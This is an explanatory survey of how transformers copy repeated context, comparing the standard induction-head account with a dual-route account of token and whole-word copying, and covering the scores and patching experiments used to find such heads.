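# Token copying, dual routes and associative memory: rival accounts of how transformers use repeated context and let it override stored knowledge

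## Attention, copying and the two sources of a prediction

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Almost all large language models use the transformer, a neural network design whose central operation, attention, moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. After that the weights stay fixed, and a prediction can draw on both what they store from training and the text in the prompt.

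The two sources usually lead to the same prediction. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, give an example where they don't. Every model they tested continued the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". But when they put the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago." in front of the prompt, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, continued with "Chicago". The added sentence is true and gives no reason to change the answer. LLaMA-7B, a larger model from Meta, needed more repetition, and the example that changed its answer to "Chicago" had eight copies of the sentence. These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but their weights are public, so researchers can examine them and change individual parts.

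A prompt can change the answer that a model would give from stored knowledge. Jiang and colleagues call this effect context hijacking, and other papers use the term knowledge hijacking. Context override is a more neutral name, since the effect is not always a fault. If the first page of a novel moves the Eiffel Tower to Chicago, "Chicago" is the right continuation of a later sentence about where the tower is.

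### From text to probabilities

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of often fifty thousand entries or more. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. A preceding space can also change the split. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that "Ralph" may be one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Llama-2-7b, the model used for most of the illustrations in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". To repeat "windowpane" from earlier in its prompt, Llama-2-7b therefore has to make three predictions in a row.

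Every token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

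After the last layer the model compares the stream at the final position with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, using the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add up). The resulting score is the token's logit. A function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. If the logit of "Paris" is 2 higher than that of "Chicago", then "Paris" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the other tokens score. Because the stream is a sum, this difference is also a sum of contributions from each component of the network, apart from a normalising step that rescales the stream. When stored knowledge favours one of these tokens and the prompt favours the other, the total determines which is more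 probable.

The simplest form of stored knowledge appears in a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the output. The whole model is the product $W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ is the matrix of embeddings and $W_U$ is the matrix of output vectors. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, which are the probabilities that one token directly follows another. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. Bigram statistics are nearly useless for the Eiffel Tower prompt, because the last token is "of" and almost anything can follow it. To predict either "Paris" or "Chicago", the model has to bring information from earlier positions to the last one.

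### What one attention head does

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. Each layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices: query ($W_Q$), key ($W_K$), value ($W_V$) and output ($W_O$).

Take a head at position $t$, where the stream holds the vector $x_t$. The head multiplies $x_t$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, which serves as a search term. It multiplies the vector at each position $s$, up to and including $t$, by $W_K$ to get a key, which serves as a label to match against. The dot product of query and key is the score of position $s$, and a softmax over the positions turns these scores into attention weights $a_{ts}$ that sum to one. (Real models first divide the scores by a constant.) Then the head multiplies each position's vector by $W_V$, averages the results according to the attention weights, multiplies by $W_O$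 and adds the outcome to the stream at $t$:

$$\text{head}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, W_V x_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{(W_Q x_t)\cdot (W_K x_s)}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{(W_Q x_t)\cdot (W_K x_r)}}$$

A head "attends to" a position when that position receives much of the weight.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that this formula separates into two nearly independent parts. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what effect it has at its destination. In the simplest sense, a head copies when its value and output matrices together turn a token's embedding into a higher logit for that same token. Such heads are common. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, 10 of the 12 heads copied significantly by their measure. They also acknowledged that copying is hard to define, because in slightly larger models they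 saw heads that copied the gender, number or tense of nearby words but not the words themselves.

So a copying head that attended to "Chicago" from the final "of" would raise the logit of "Chicago", which is one way the context could override stored knowledge. Jiang and colleagues doubt that it is the only way.

### Where stored associations sit

In a standard transformer layer a feed-forward layer follows the attention heads. (Many papers call it an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron.) It treats each position separately, so it can't move anything from one token to another. What it can do is react to what the stream already holds. The usual reading of it comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who write the layer as

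$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $k_i$ acts as a pattern detector. (Geva and colleagues call it a key, but it has nothing to do with the keys in attention.) When the input matches $k_i$, the layer adds the paired value $v_i$ to the stream, and $v_i$ can favour particular next tokens. A pair whose key matches the Eiffel Tower and whose value favours "Paris" would be a stored fact in the most literal sense.

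The comparison with a lookup table fits the keys better than the values. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked annotators to examine the text fragments that activated each key most. The annotators found a recognisable pattern for every key, such as fragments that end in the middle of a time range. In the lower layers, the token a value ranked highest almost never matched the token that came after its key's top-activating fragment. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, well above chance (0.0004%) but far below what a lookup table would produce. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's key-value pairs, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was a token that no single pair ranked first.

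So a fact is probably spread over many pairs. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *MLPs are Hebbians*, arguing from storage capacity that theories that put each fact in its own neuron can't explain how many facts trained models fit into their parameters. Like most of the field, they still locate factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers. But attention matrices are weights too, so training could also store associations there.

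### In-context learning and in-context knowledge

In-context learning is a model's use of information or examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of measuring it. The first is few-shot learning, where the prompt shows a handful of solved examples, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to solve the next one. The second uses loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Loss falls as a text goes on because the model has more context to use, and the paper measures the drop between the 50th and the 500th token. A head that only repeats names from earlier in a document will improve the second measure but may not help with translation. Many disagreements about what copying heads are good for begin with this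 difference. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) extends the term further, to any learned use of earlier context, including simple memory.

Stored knowledge is what a model's weights hold from training, and theory papers often call it global knowledge. In-context knowledge is what the model can learn only from the present prompt. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "global" in this way and separates the two kinds cleanly by building artificial training texts. Most bigrams in these texts follow the same statistics everywhere, so the weights can hold them. The token that follows a few "trigger" tokens changes from one text to another, and a model can find it only by looking at what followed the trigger earlier in the same text.

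Real prompts don't always set in-context knowledge against stored knowledge. A model may have stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" contains no claim that competes with it. The prompt still overrides the stored fact, which suggests that at least some overrides don't involve weighing one claim against another.

### Ablation and activation patching

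Most of the evidence about these components comes from interfering with them. In ablation, a crude form of this, researchers replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and see what the model can no longer do. If the model mostly stops copying when a head is ablated, it was relying on that head, at least for the prompts tested.

The reverse inference, that a head contributes little because removing it changes little, is much weaker. A well-studied test case is the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three heads supply much of the signal for that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit gap between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing these backups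 as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such self-repair across model families and sizes, though it was incomplete and varied a good deal from prompt to prompt.

Researchers disagree about why later components seem to compensate for an ablated one. Gong and colleagues describe backups that stay dormant until the ablation activates them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that later components already push against the component in the intact model, in proportion to its signal, and that removing the signal removes the push. The paper adds that zero and mean ablation remove different amounts of signal on different prompts, so two ablation scores may not be comparable. On either view, a small drop after ablation is poor evidence that a component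 is unimportant.

Activation patching is a more targeted method that copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with a pair of prompts close to the running example. An experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one value with its saved counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that value carried information about which landmark the prompt was about.

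The direction of activation patching affects which components a researcher finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes putting a good value into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from putting a corrupted value into a good run, which tests whether it is necessary. Its toy example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, so a researcher who ran only that test would miss the head. Corrupting the parts one at a time finds both. But if two heads are redundant, corrupting either one alone has no effect, while restoring either one is enough to recover the behaviour.

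Patching also finds only the components that handle whatever differs between the two prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals components that handle the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian reveals those that handle the language. Patching misses any component that does the same thing in both runs, even if the model depends on it. The metric can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits to probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. But a patch that merely damages the model can also increase the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, which looks like a recovery of the right answer.

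### Three accounts

Researchers have developed three accounts of how transformers use repeated context. The standard account identifies the circuit that copies. This induction circuit is a pair of attention heads in different layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it. Feucht and colleagues' dual-route model describes what the heads copy. It keeps the token-copying heads and adds others that carry the meaning of a whole word, so that "windowpane" can be copied as one unit instead of three. The associative-memory account describes how the weights store the operation. It treats a weight matrix as a collection of paired vectors, where presenting one member of a pair retrieves the other. Bietti and colleagues worked out this account for the induction circuit, and *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2024)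 extended it to the balance between prompt and stored knowledge.

The accounts answer different questions, so they can all be right about the same network. Bietti and colleagues, for example, use a theory of how matrices store pairs to explain the heads that do the copying. Accounts can conflict when they make broader claims. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in large models. If few-shot learning survives the removal of those heads, that counts against the proposal, even if the circuit works exactly as described. The accounts also differ on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If copying explains the override, some head carried "Chicago" from the prompt to the output. If the prompt instead acts as a cue for memory, the answer could come from the weights, and a related word might produce it even if "Chicago" never appeared in the prompt.

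## The standard account: a two-head circuit that matches and copies tokens

Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. One of their test texts was the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which repeats the name "Dursley". "The Dursleys" consists of four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name first appears, a model has little basis for predicting "leys" after "urs", but when the name appears again, the model can use the token that followed "urs" before.

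At the first "leys", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back, to "urs", and adds a transformed copy of that token's embedding to the residual stream. This copy tags the position as "preceded by urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head in the second layer computes a query from it and compares the query with keys computed from the tags. The best match is the key at the first "leys", so the head attends there, and its value and output matrices raise the logit of "leys".

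Let $e_s$ be the embedding of the token at position $s$, and let $P$ be the product of the previous-token head's output and value matrices. After the first layer, the stream at $s$ holds roughly $e_s + P e_{s-1}$. For a current token at position $t$, the part of the induction head's score that matters is

$$(W_Q e_t)\cdot(W_K P e_{s-1})$$

This compares the current token with the token *before* position $s$. The head uses the token at $s$ only for copying, after the match. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement K-composition, because one head's output feeds into another head's keys.

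The circuit doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it should also work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right places. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to a special marker at the start of the text and does nothing.

### Why one layer is not enough

The stream entering the first layer holds only each position's own token and, in some models, its place in the text. A first-layer head can't give "leys" a high score for following "urs", because the stream at "leys" doesn't yet contain information about the previous token.

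One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Their heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on statistics stored in the weights, and raise the logits of those tokens. They make odd mistakes because each head computes where to attend separately from which tokens to promote. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

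Later work proved the limit. According to *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer to do the same task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states that the size of a one-layer model must grow at least in proportion to the number of tokens in the text. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no feed-forward layers, are enough.

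### The prefix-matching score

Tracing weights in this way is much harder in a large model. Olsson and colleagues therefore looked for heads that *behave* like induction heads. They generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times and put a start marker in front. From the second copy onwards, they measured how much attention a head gave to the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token. The average is the head's prefix-matching score. If $L$ is the length of the sequence and the start marker sits at position 0,

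$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\;\sum_{m\ge 1,\; mL<t} a_{t,\;t-mL+1}$$

where $T$ contains every position from the second copy onwards, $a_{t,s}$ is the attention weight from $t$ to $s$, and each $m$ picks out one earlier copy.

In the sequence "lamp seven ox lamp seven ox", which is three random tokens repeated once, the scored positions are 4, 5 and 6. At each one, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token last time: the first "seven" for "lamp", the first "ox" for "seven", and the second "lamp" for "ox". If the head gives these targets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention, it scores 0.8, the average. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives them 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, and scores 0.17. On the full test, an even spread scores only about 0.03. A previous-token head scores zero because it attends to none of the targets.

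Olsson and colleagues also scored copying, which is how much a head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to compared with the other tokens in the sequence. This score runs from −1 to 1. Feucht and colleagues use a variant of prefix matching called next-token matching. They weight attention by the length of the value vector at each position, which discounts attention to the start marker.

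### The case for a much broader role

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do far more than repeat names, and that large transformers contain circuits that use the same or a similar mechanism to complete patterns approximately. After [A\*][B\*] … [A], such a circuit makes the model more likely to predict [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in some internal representation. They also proposed that these circuits might be "the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large models, by which they meant in-context learning as measured by loss, not few-shot learning. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

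The word "approximately" matters for the Eiffel Tower prompt. The prompt's last token, "of", occurs nowhere earlier, so a head that needs an exact match has nothing to copy there. Such a head would promote "Chicago" a few tokens too early, right after "in". To promote "Chicago" at the end, a head would have to treat "in the city of" as similar to "in".

The evidence came from 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using context early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before this window, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the gap stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. (Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A drop of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable.) Induction heads formed in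 the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

Predictions for individual tokens changed during the window in line with the account. The model got much better at predicting "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys". It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". So a copying head can push a model towards a wrong answer merely because the text has repeated that answer.

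*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later found the same coincidence on an artificial task, and other researchers have built theories of it. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a waiting time that grows with the square of the context length.

A coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, though, and Olsson and colleagues discuss several ways it could mislead. Models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. The larger models had only 14 or 15 training snapshots, so "the same window" is less precise for them. The constant gap of 0.4 nats could also hide later changes of mechanism, since the loss at the 50th token kept improving.

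They therefore changed the architecture as well. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key at a position with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer what the previous-token head normally supplies. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. This is better evidence than timing alone, but it mainly shows that induction is a minimal way to get the improvement. A large model may have others.

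Ablation gave the strongest evidence. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time while holding the attention patterns fixed, more than 50,000 times in all. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Each head's contribution is fairly easy to isolate in these models, because the logits are a sum of contributions from the heads plus a term that depends only on the current token. Feed-forward layers make this harder, because such a layer may work with input from either of two heads, and this redundancy hides what each head contributes. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their large models.

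They graded each argument themselves. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the *majority* of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time in training | medium | medium | medium |
| Smeared keys shift the improvement | medium | medium | weak |
| Ablation reduces in-context learning | strong | medium | none |
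| The mechanism explains the behaviour | weak | none | none |
| Some induction heads do more abstract tasks | none | none | plausibility |
| Small and large models look alike | none | none | analogy |

The most interesting evidence for large models comes from abstract tasks. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 also followed a sentence across English, French and German, attending to the words that should come next. Another head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From the colon, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. But a few examples can't establish a majority. Feucht and colleagues, among others, have since tested the role of these heads by ablating them in larger models.

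### Two definitions of an induction head

Elhage and colleagues described a two-head circuit in which the second head, the induction head, gets its keys from a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues instead defined an induction head by its behaviour, as any head that matches prefixes and copies tokens on sequences of repeated random tokens.

A head can fit the behavioural definition without using the circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different method, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position, and the induction head then attends one position later. The earlier head's output enters through the induction head's query, not its key, but the induction head would pass the same behavioural test.

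The simple description is incomplete even in two-layer attention-only models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His team replaced the heads' attention with idealised patterns and measured how much of the loss from ablation each pattern recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches and to the first token recovered only about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%.

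The behavioural test also shows little about what a head does on ordinary text. Repetition is the only useful pattern in repeated random tokens, so a head with a more complicated function may use it there. The translation head, for example, had a copying score of only 0.20.

Arguments go wrong when they take the mechanism from one definition and the importance from the other. Researchers know in some detail how induction heads work in small attention-only models. Heads that pass the behavioural test may also do much of the in-context learning in large models. It doesn't follow that anyone knows how large models learn in context, because the heads in the large models may work differently. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows how readily the caveats disappear. Its introduction treats it as well known that induction heads produce in-context learning, which is much stronger than what Olsson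 and colleagues claimed for large models. (Its theorems about two-layer transformers don't depend on this.)

### Longer matches and related words

The "Mrs Potter" mistake comes from matching on too little text, and a natural extension is to match on more. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes n-gram heads, which look for earlier occurrences of the last several tokens. Building such heads into a transformer lowered its perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss) on natural text by 6.7%. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two layers can represent matches of any fixed length.

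Long exact matches are rare, however, and several earlier matches may disagree about what comes next. A good predictor has to combine them. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained small attention-only models on sequences in which each token depended on the two before it, and the models eventually made the best possible predictions. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how an induction circuit can use partial matches too. Each earlier position $s$ adds a vote for the token $x_s$ that stands there:

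$$P(\text{next}=m)\;\propto\;\sum_{s:\,x_s=m}\exp\Big(\sum_{r\in M_s}\beta_r\Big)$$

Here $M_s$ lists which of the preceding tokens match the current context, and $\beta_r$ is the weight of a match $r$ places back. Suppose the circuit compares two tokens and each match has weight 2. A full match then gets $e^4$ (about 55) votes, a one-token match gets about 7.4, and a position with no match gets one. With very large weights, only full matches count, which is the usual description of induction. Trained transformers showed the predicted attention patterns, though on artificial sequences.

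The other extension changes what the head promotes. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the logit of a related one. In their illustration, a head attends to "pen" and promotes "writing", which the text has linked to it. They tested seven such relations in InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, and found 5 to 15 heads for each, so a head can retrieve something other than the token it attends to. Many of the phrases in their texts were several tokens long, and they replaced each one with a single capital letter before measuring. This made the relations easier to measure, but it means the results don't show how a model handles a word made of several tokens.

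### When words differ in length

Translation raises the same problem. Olsson and colleagues suggested that an induction head could translate word by word. It would find an earlier word in the other language similar to the current one, look at what followed it, and raise the probability of a similar word. This is easy to picture when each word is one token, but Feucht and colleagues point out that the French "pommes de terre" takes four tokens while the English "potatoes" takes two, "pot" and "atoes".

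Suppose a model has "pommes de terre" in its prompt and is about to write "potatoes". A head that attends to the next French token gets only "p", which carries almost no information about the meaning. Even the whole word "pommes" would be misleading, since alone it means "apples". The meaning becomes clear only at "terre". Once the model has written "pot", no French token corresponds to "atoes".

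Olsson and colleagues noticed something similar in their translation head. Its attention pattern was irregular because the languages differ in word order and token length, and it did not always directly raise the logit of the right word. They guessed that later layers process its output further. Earlier layers might also combine the meaning of "pommes de terre" at a single position, where a head could read it. Either process would preserve the idea of approximate induction, but the head would then copy a word's meaning rather than a token.

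## The dual-route account: heads that copy tokens and heads that copy whole words

Feucht and colleagues propose that language models copy tokens and meanings in parallel. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the standard account. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and carry the meaning of the whole word forward. A model can repeat "windowpane" by either route. Nonsense has to go token by token, while a translation has to go by meaning. (The name comes from a theory in psychology, according to which people read either by sounding out letters or by recognising whole words.)

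"Concept" here refers only to a word or name that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. A head can copy such a word as one unit only if the word's meaning is stored at a single position where the head can read it.

### Why the last token carries the word

Attention never draws on later positions, so at "Space" a model can't yet distinguish the Space Needle from a space station or the film *Space Jam*, and it can't retrieve facts about Seattle until it reaches "Needle". Sometimes the early tokens leave little doubt about the name, as "The", "E" and "iff" do for the Eiffel Tower. But the whole name is certain to be available only from its last token onward.

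Split words have the same problem, often worse. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these pieces means north or east. Detokenization is the process that turns such pieces into a representation of the word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

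The most direct evidence comes from Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*. They took the vector at the last token of a multi-token word and inserted it in place of the word in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. If Llama-2-7b wrote out all of the word's tokens, the single vector must have identified the word. This worked for 77% of multi-token words from at least one layer, usually after three to five layers. The other 23%, which failed at every layer, may have no whole-word representation, in which case a model could copy them only token by token.

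In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama-2-7b assembles a word from its tokens. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, so that they could compare the result with the intact word's vector. The model recovers "poor" well from "po" and "or", but recovers "error" badly from "err" and "or". In 6,409 such pairs, where the two words share their last token, they copied the second layer's attention output at that token from the successful run into the failed one. Across all the pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a successful reconstruction of the other run's word. In pairs that shared their first token instead, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", copying the attention output made almost no difference, but copying the feed-forward layer's output closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings in information about the earlier token,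 and the feed-forward layer combines it with the current one. They found the same two steps in twelve models, though in some the process took up to ten layers.

The two papers disagree about the second step. Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward layers as retrieving the word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the feed-forward output up and down and saw the result change smoothly, which they take as evidence that the layers don't look up a discrete entry. Their method can't settle the question for words like "northeastern", because these have no intact version to compare with.

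### Token erasure

A head that attends to the last token of a word might still be copying tokens, if the vector at that position just stores the word's tokens separately. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. For each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they trained probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at one position.

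Feucht and colleagues expected that the vector at "Wars" might contain a readable trace of "Star". Instead, at the ends of names, the probes got much worse in the early layers at identifying both the preceding tokens and the current one. At "Wars", accuracy fell for both "Star" and "Wars". The same pattern appeared at the ends of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles, but not at other positions, including earlier tokens of the same names. They call the effect token erasure and suggest that the model overwrites the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole.

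When a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The effect is also a poor way to detect individual words. Feucht and colleagues built a score that rises when a sequence loses information about its own tokens and falls when it loses information about tokens outside it. They used it to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into likely units. For Llama-2-7b, about 45% of the sequences it recovered were multi-token words or names, but it missed nearly all the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% were words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases, perhaps because that model has a vocabulary four times as large and splits fewer words.

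Still, erasure makes simple token copying from the last position less likely. If "windowpane" is readable at "ane" mainly as a meaning, a head that attends there copies that meaning, and later layers have to convert it back into "window", "p" and "ane". The 2022 study that introduced detokenization also found neurons in late layers that seem to do this conversion.

### Patching a head and looking one token further ahead

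To find heads that carry whole words, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching. Their example is "waxwing", a bird whose name consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains some random tokens followed by the word, then a line break, then the same random tokens and only the first token of the word. The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but other random tokens replace everything before the line break. With three random tokens, the prompts might look like this:

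| Prompt | Before the line break | After the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | lamp, foo, bar, w, ax, wing | lamp, foo, bar, w |
| Corrupted | seven, ox, tree, hill, desk, car | lamp, foo, bar, w |

The experimenter runs the clean prompt and saves the output of one attention head at the second "bar". They then run the corrupted prompt twice, once normally and once with the saved output in place of the head's own output at "bar", and measure how much the substitution raises the probability of "ax" after the final "w".

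The test patches heads at "bar", where the next token to copy is "w". A head that copies single tokens would bring "w" to this position, which doesn't help predict "ax" because the prompt already supplies the "w". If the head brings "waxwing" instead, later heads can read that information from "bar" and use it at the next position. Patching at the final "w" would not separate the two kinds of head, since an ordinary token induction head would match "w" there and copy "ax". The corrupted prompt doesn't contain "ax" anywhere, so no later head can find the token by searching the text.

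Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, a set of slides, puts the idea in one line: "patch at the same place, but look one token position ahead". Averaged over a set $C$ of concepts, the increase is the head's concept copying score:

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\Big]$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the concept $c$. Suppose "ax" has a probability of 0.002 after the final "w" in the corrupted run, and patching head $h$ raises it to 0.005. Then "waxwing" adds 0.003 to the sum. The actual set had 1,024 concepts, all subjects from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass".

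For the token copying score, Feucht and colleagues replaced the concept with a span of random tokens and measured the very next token:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(h)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\Big[P_{\text{patched}}(r_1)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(r_1)\Big]$$

If "desk hill ox" replaces "waxwing", this is the increase in the probability of "desk" right after "bar". The tokens need to be random so that they have no joint meaning for a concept head to copy. With "waxwing" itself, either kind of head could increase the probability of "w". Feucht and colleagues calculated that increase too but didn't use it to classify heads.

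A head might also raise the probability of "ax" by copying several tokens at once, as a list, without representing any word. To test this, Feucht and colleagues also measured the probability of the second random token. Some heads did raise it, but in every model the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for concepts. List copying is therefore unlikely to explain the top heads. The result doesn't show that these heads carry the complete word, because the score is based on "ax" and not on "wing". A head that conveyed something vaguer, such as "a kind of bird", might also raise "ax" after "w".

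### Where the two kinds of head attend

If concept heads pick up whole words, they should attend to the place where detokenization leaves them. Feucht and colleagues measured this with two more scores. The prompt is the clean one again, except that it stops at the second "bar", and the last-token matching score is the attention from there to the end of the concept, "wing". The next-token matching score, a variant of prefix matching, uses random tokens and measures attention to the first of them. With $n$ random tokens before the concept and $m$ tokens in it,

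$$\text{LastTokenMatching}(h)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\tilde a(x'_n\to c_m),\qquad \text{NextTokenMatching}(h)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\tilde a(x'_n\to r_1)$$

where $x'_n$ is the second "bar". The tilde marks attention weighted by the length of the value vector $v_s$ at each position:

$$\tilde a_{ts}=\frac{a_{ts}\,\lVert v_s\rVert}{\sum_{r\le t}a_{tr}\,\lVert v_r\rVert}$$

The weighting matters because heads with nothing to copy tend to attend to unimportant tokens. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B went to such tokens, mainly the opening of the text and line breaks. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the start marker, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 20% to "wing", whose value vector has length 1. The products are 0.08 and 0.2, so "wing" gets 71% of the value-weighted attention.

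The two kinds of head differed as predicted. When Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane", for example, the top token heads attended to "window", while the top concept heads attended to "ane". Across the model's heads, token copying scores correlated with next-token matching at 0.63, and concept copying scores correlated with last-token matching at 0.44. Both correlations were also significant in the other three models.

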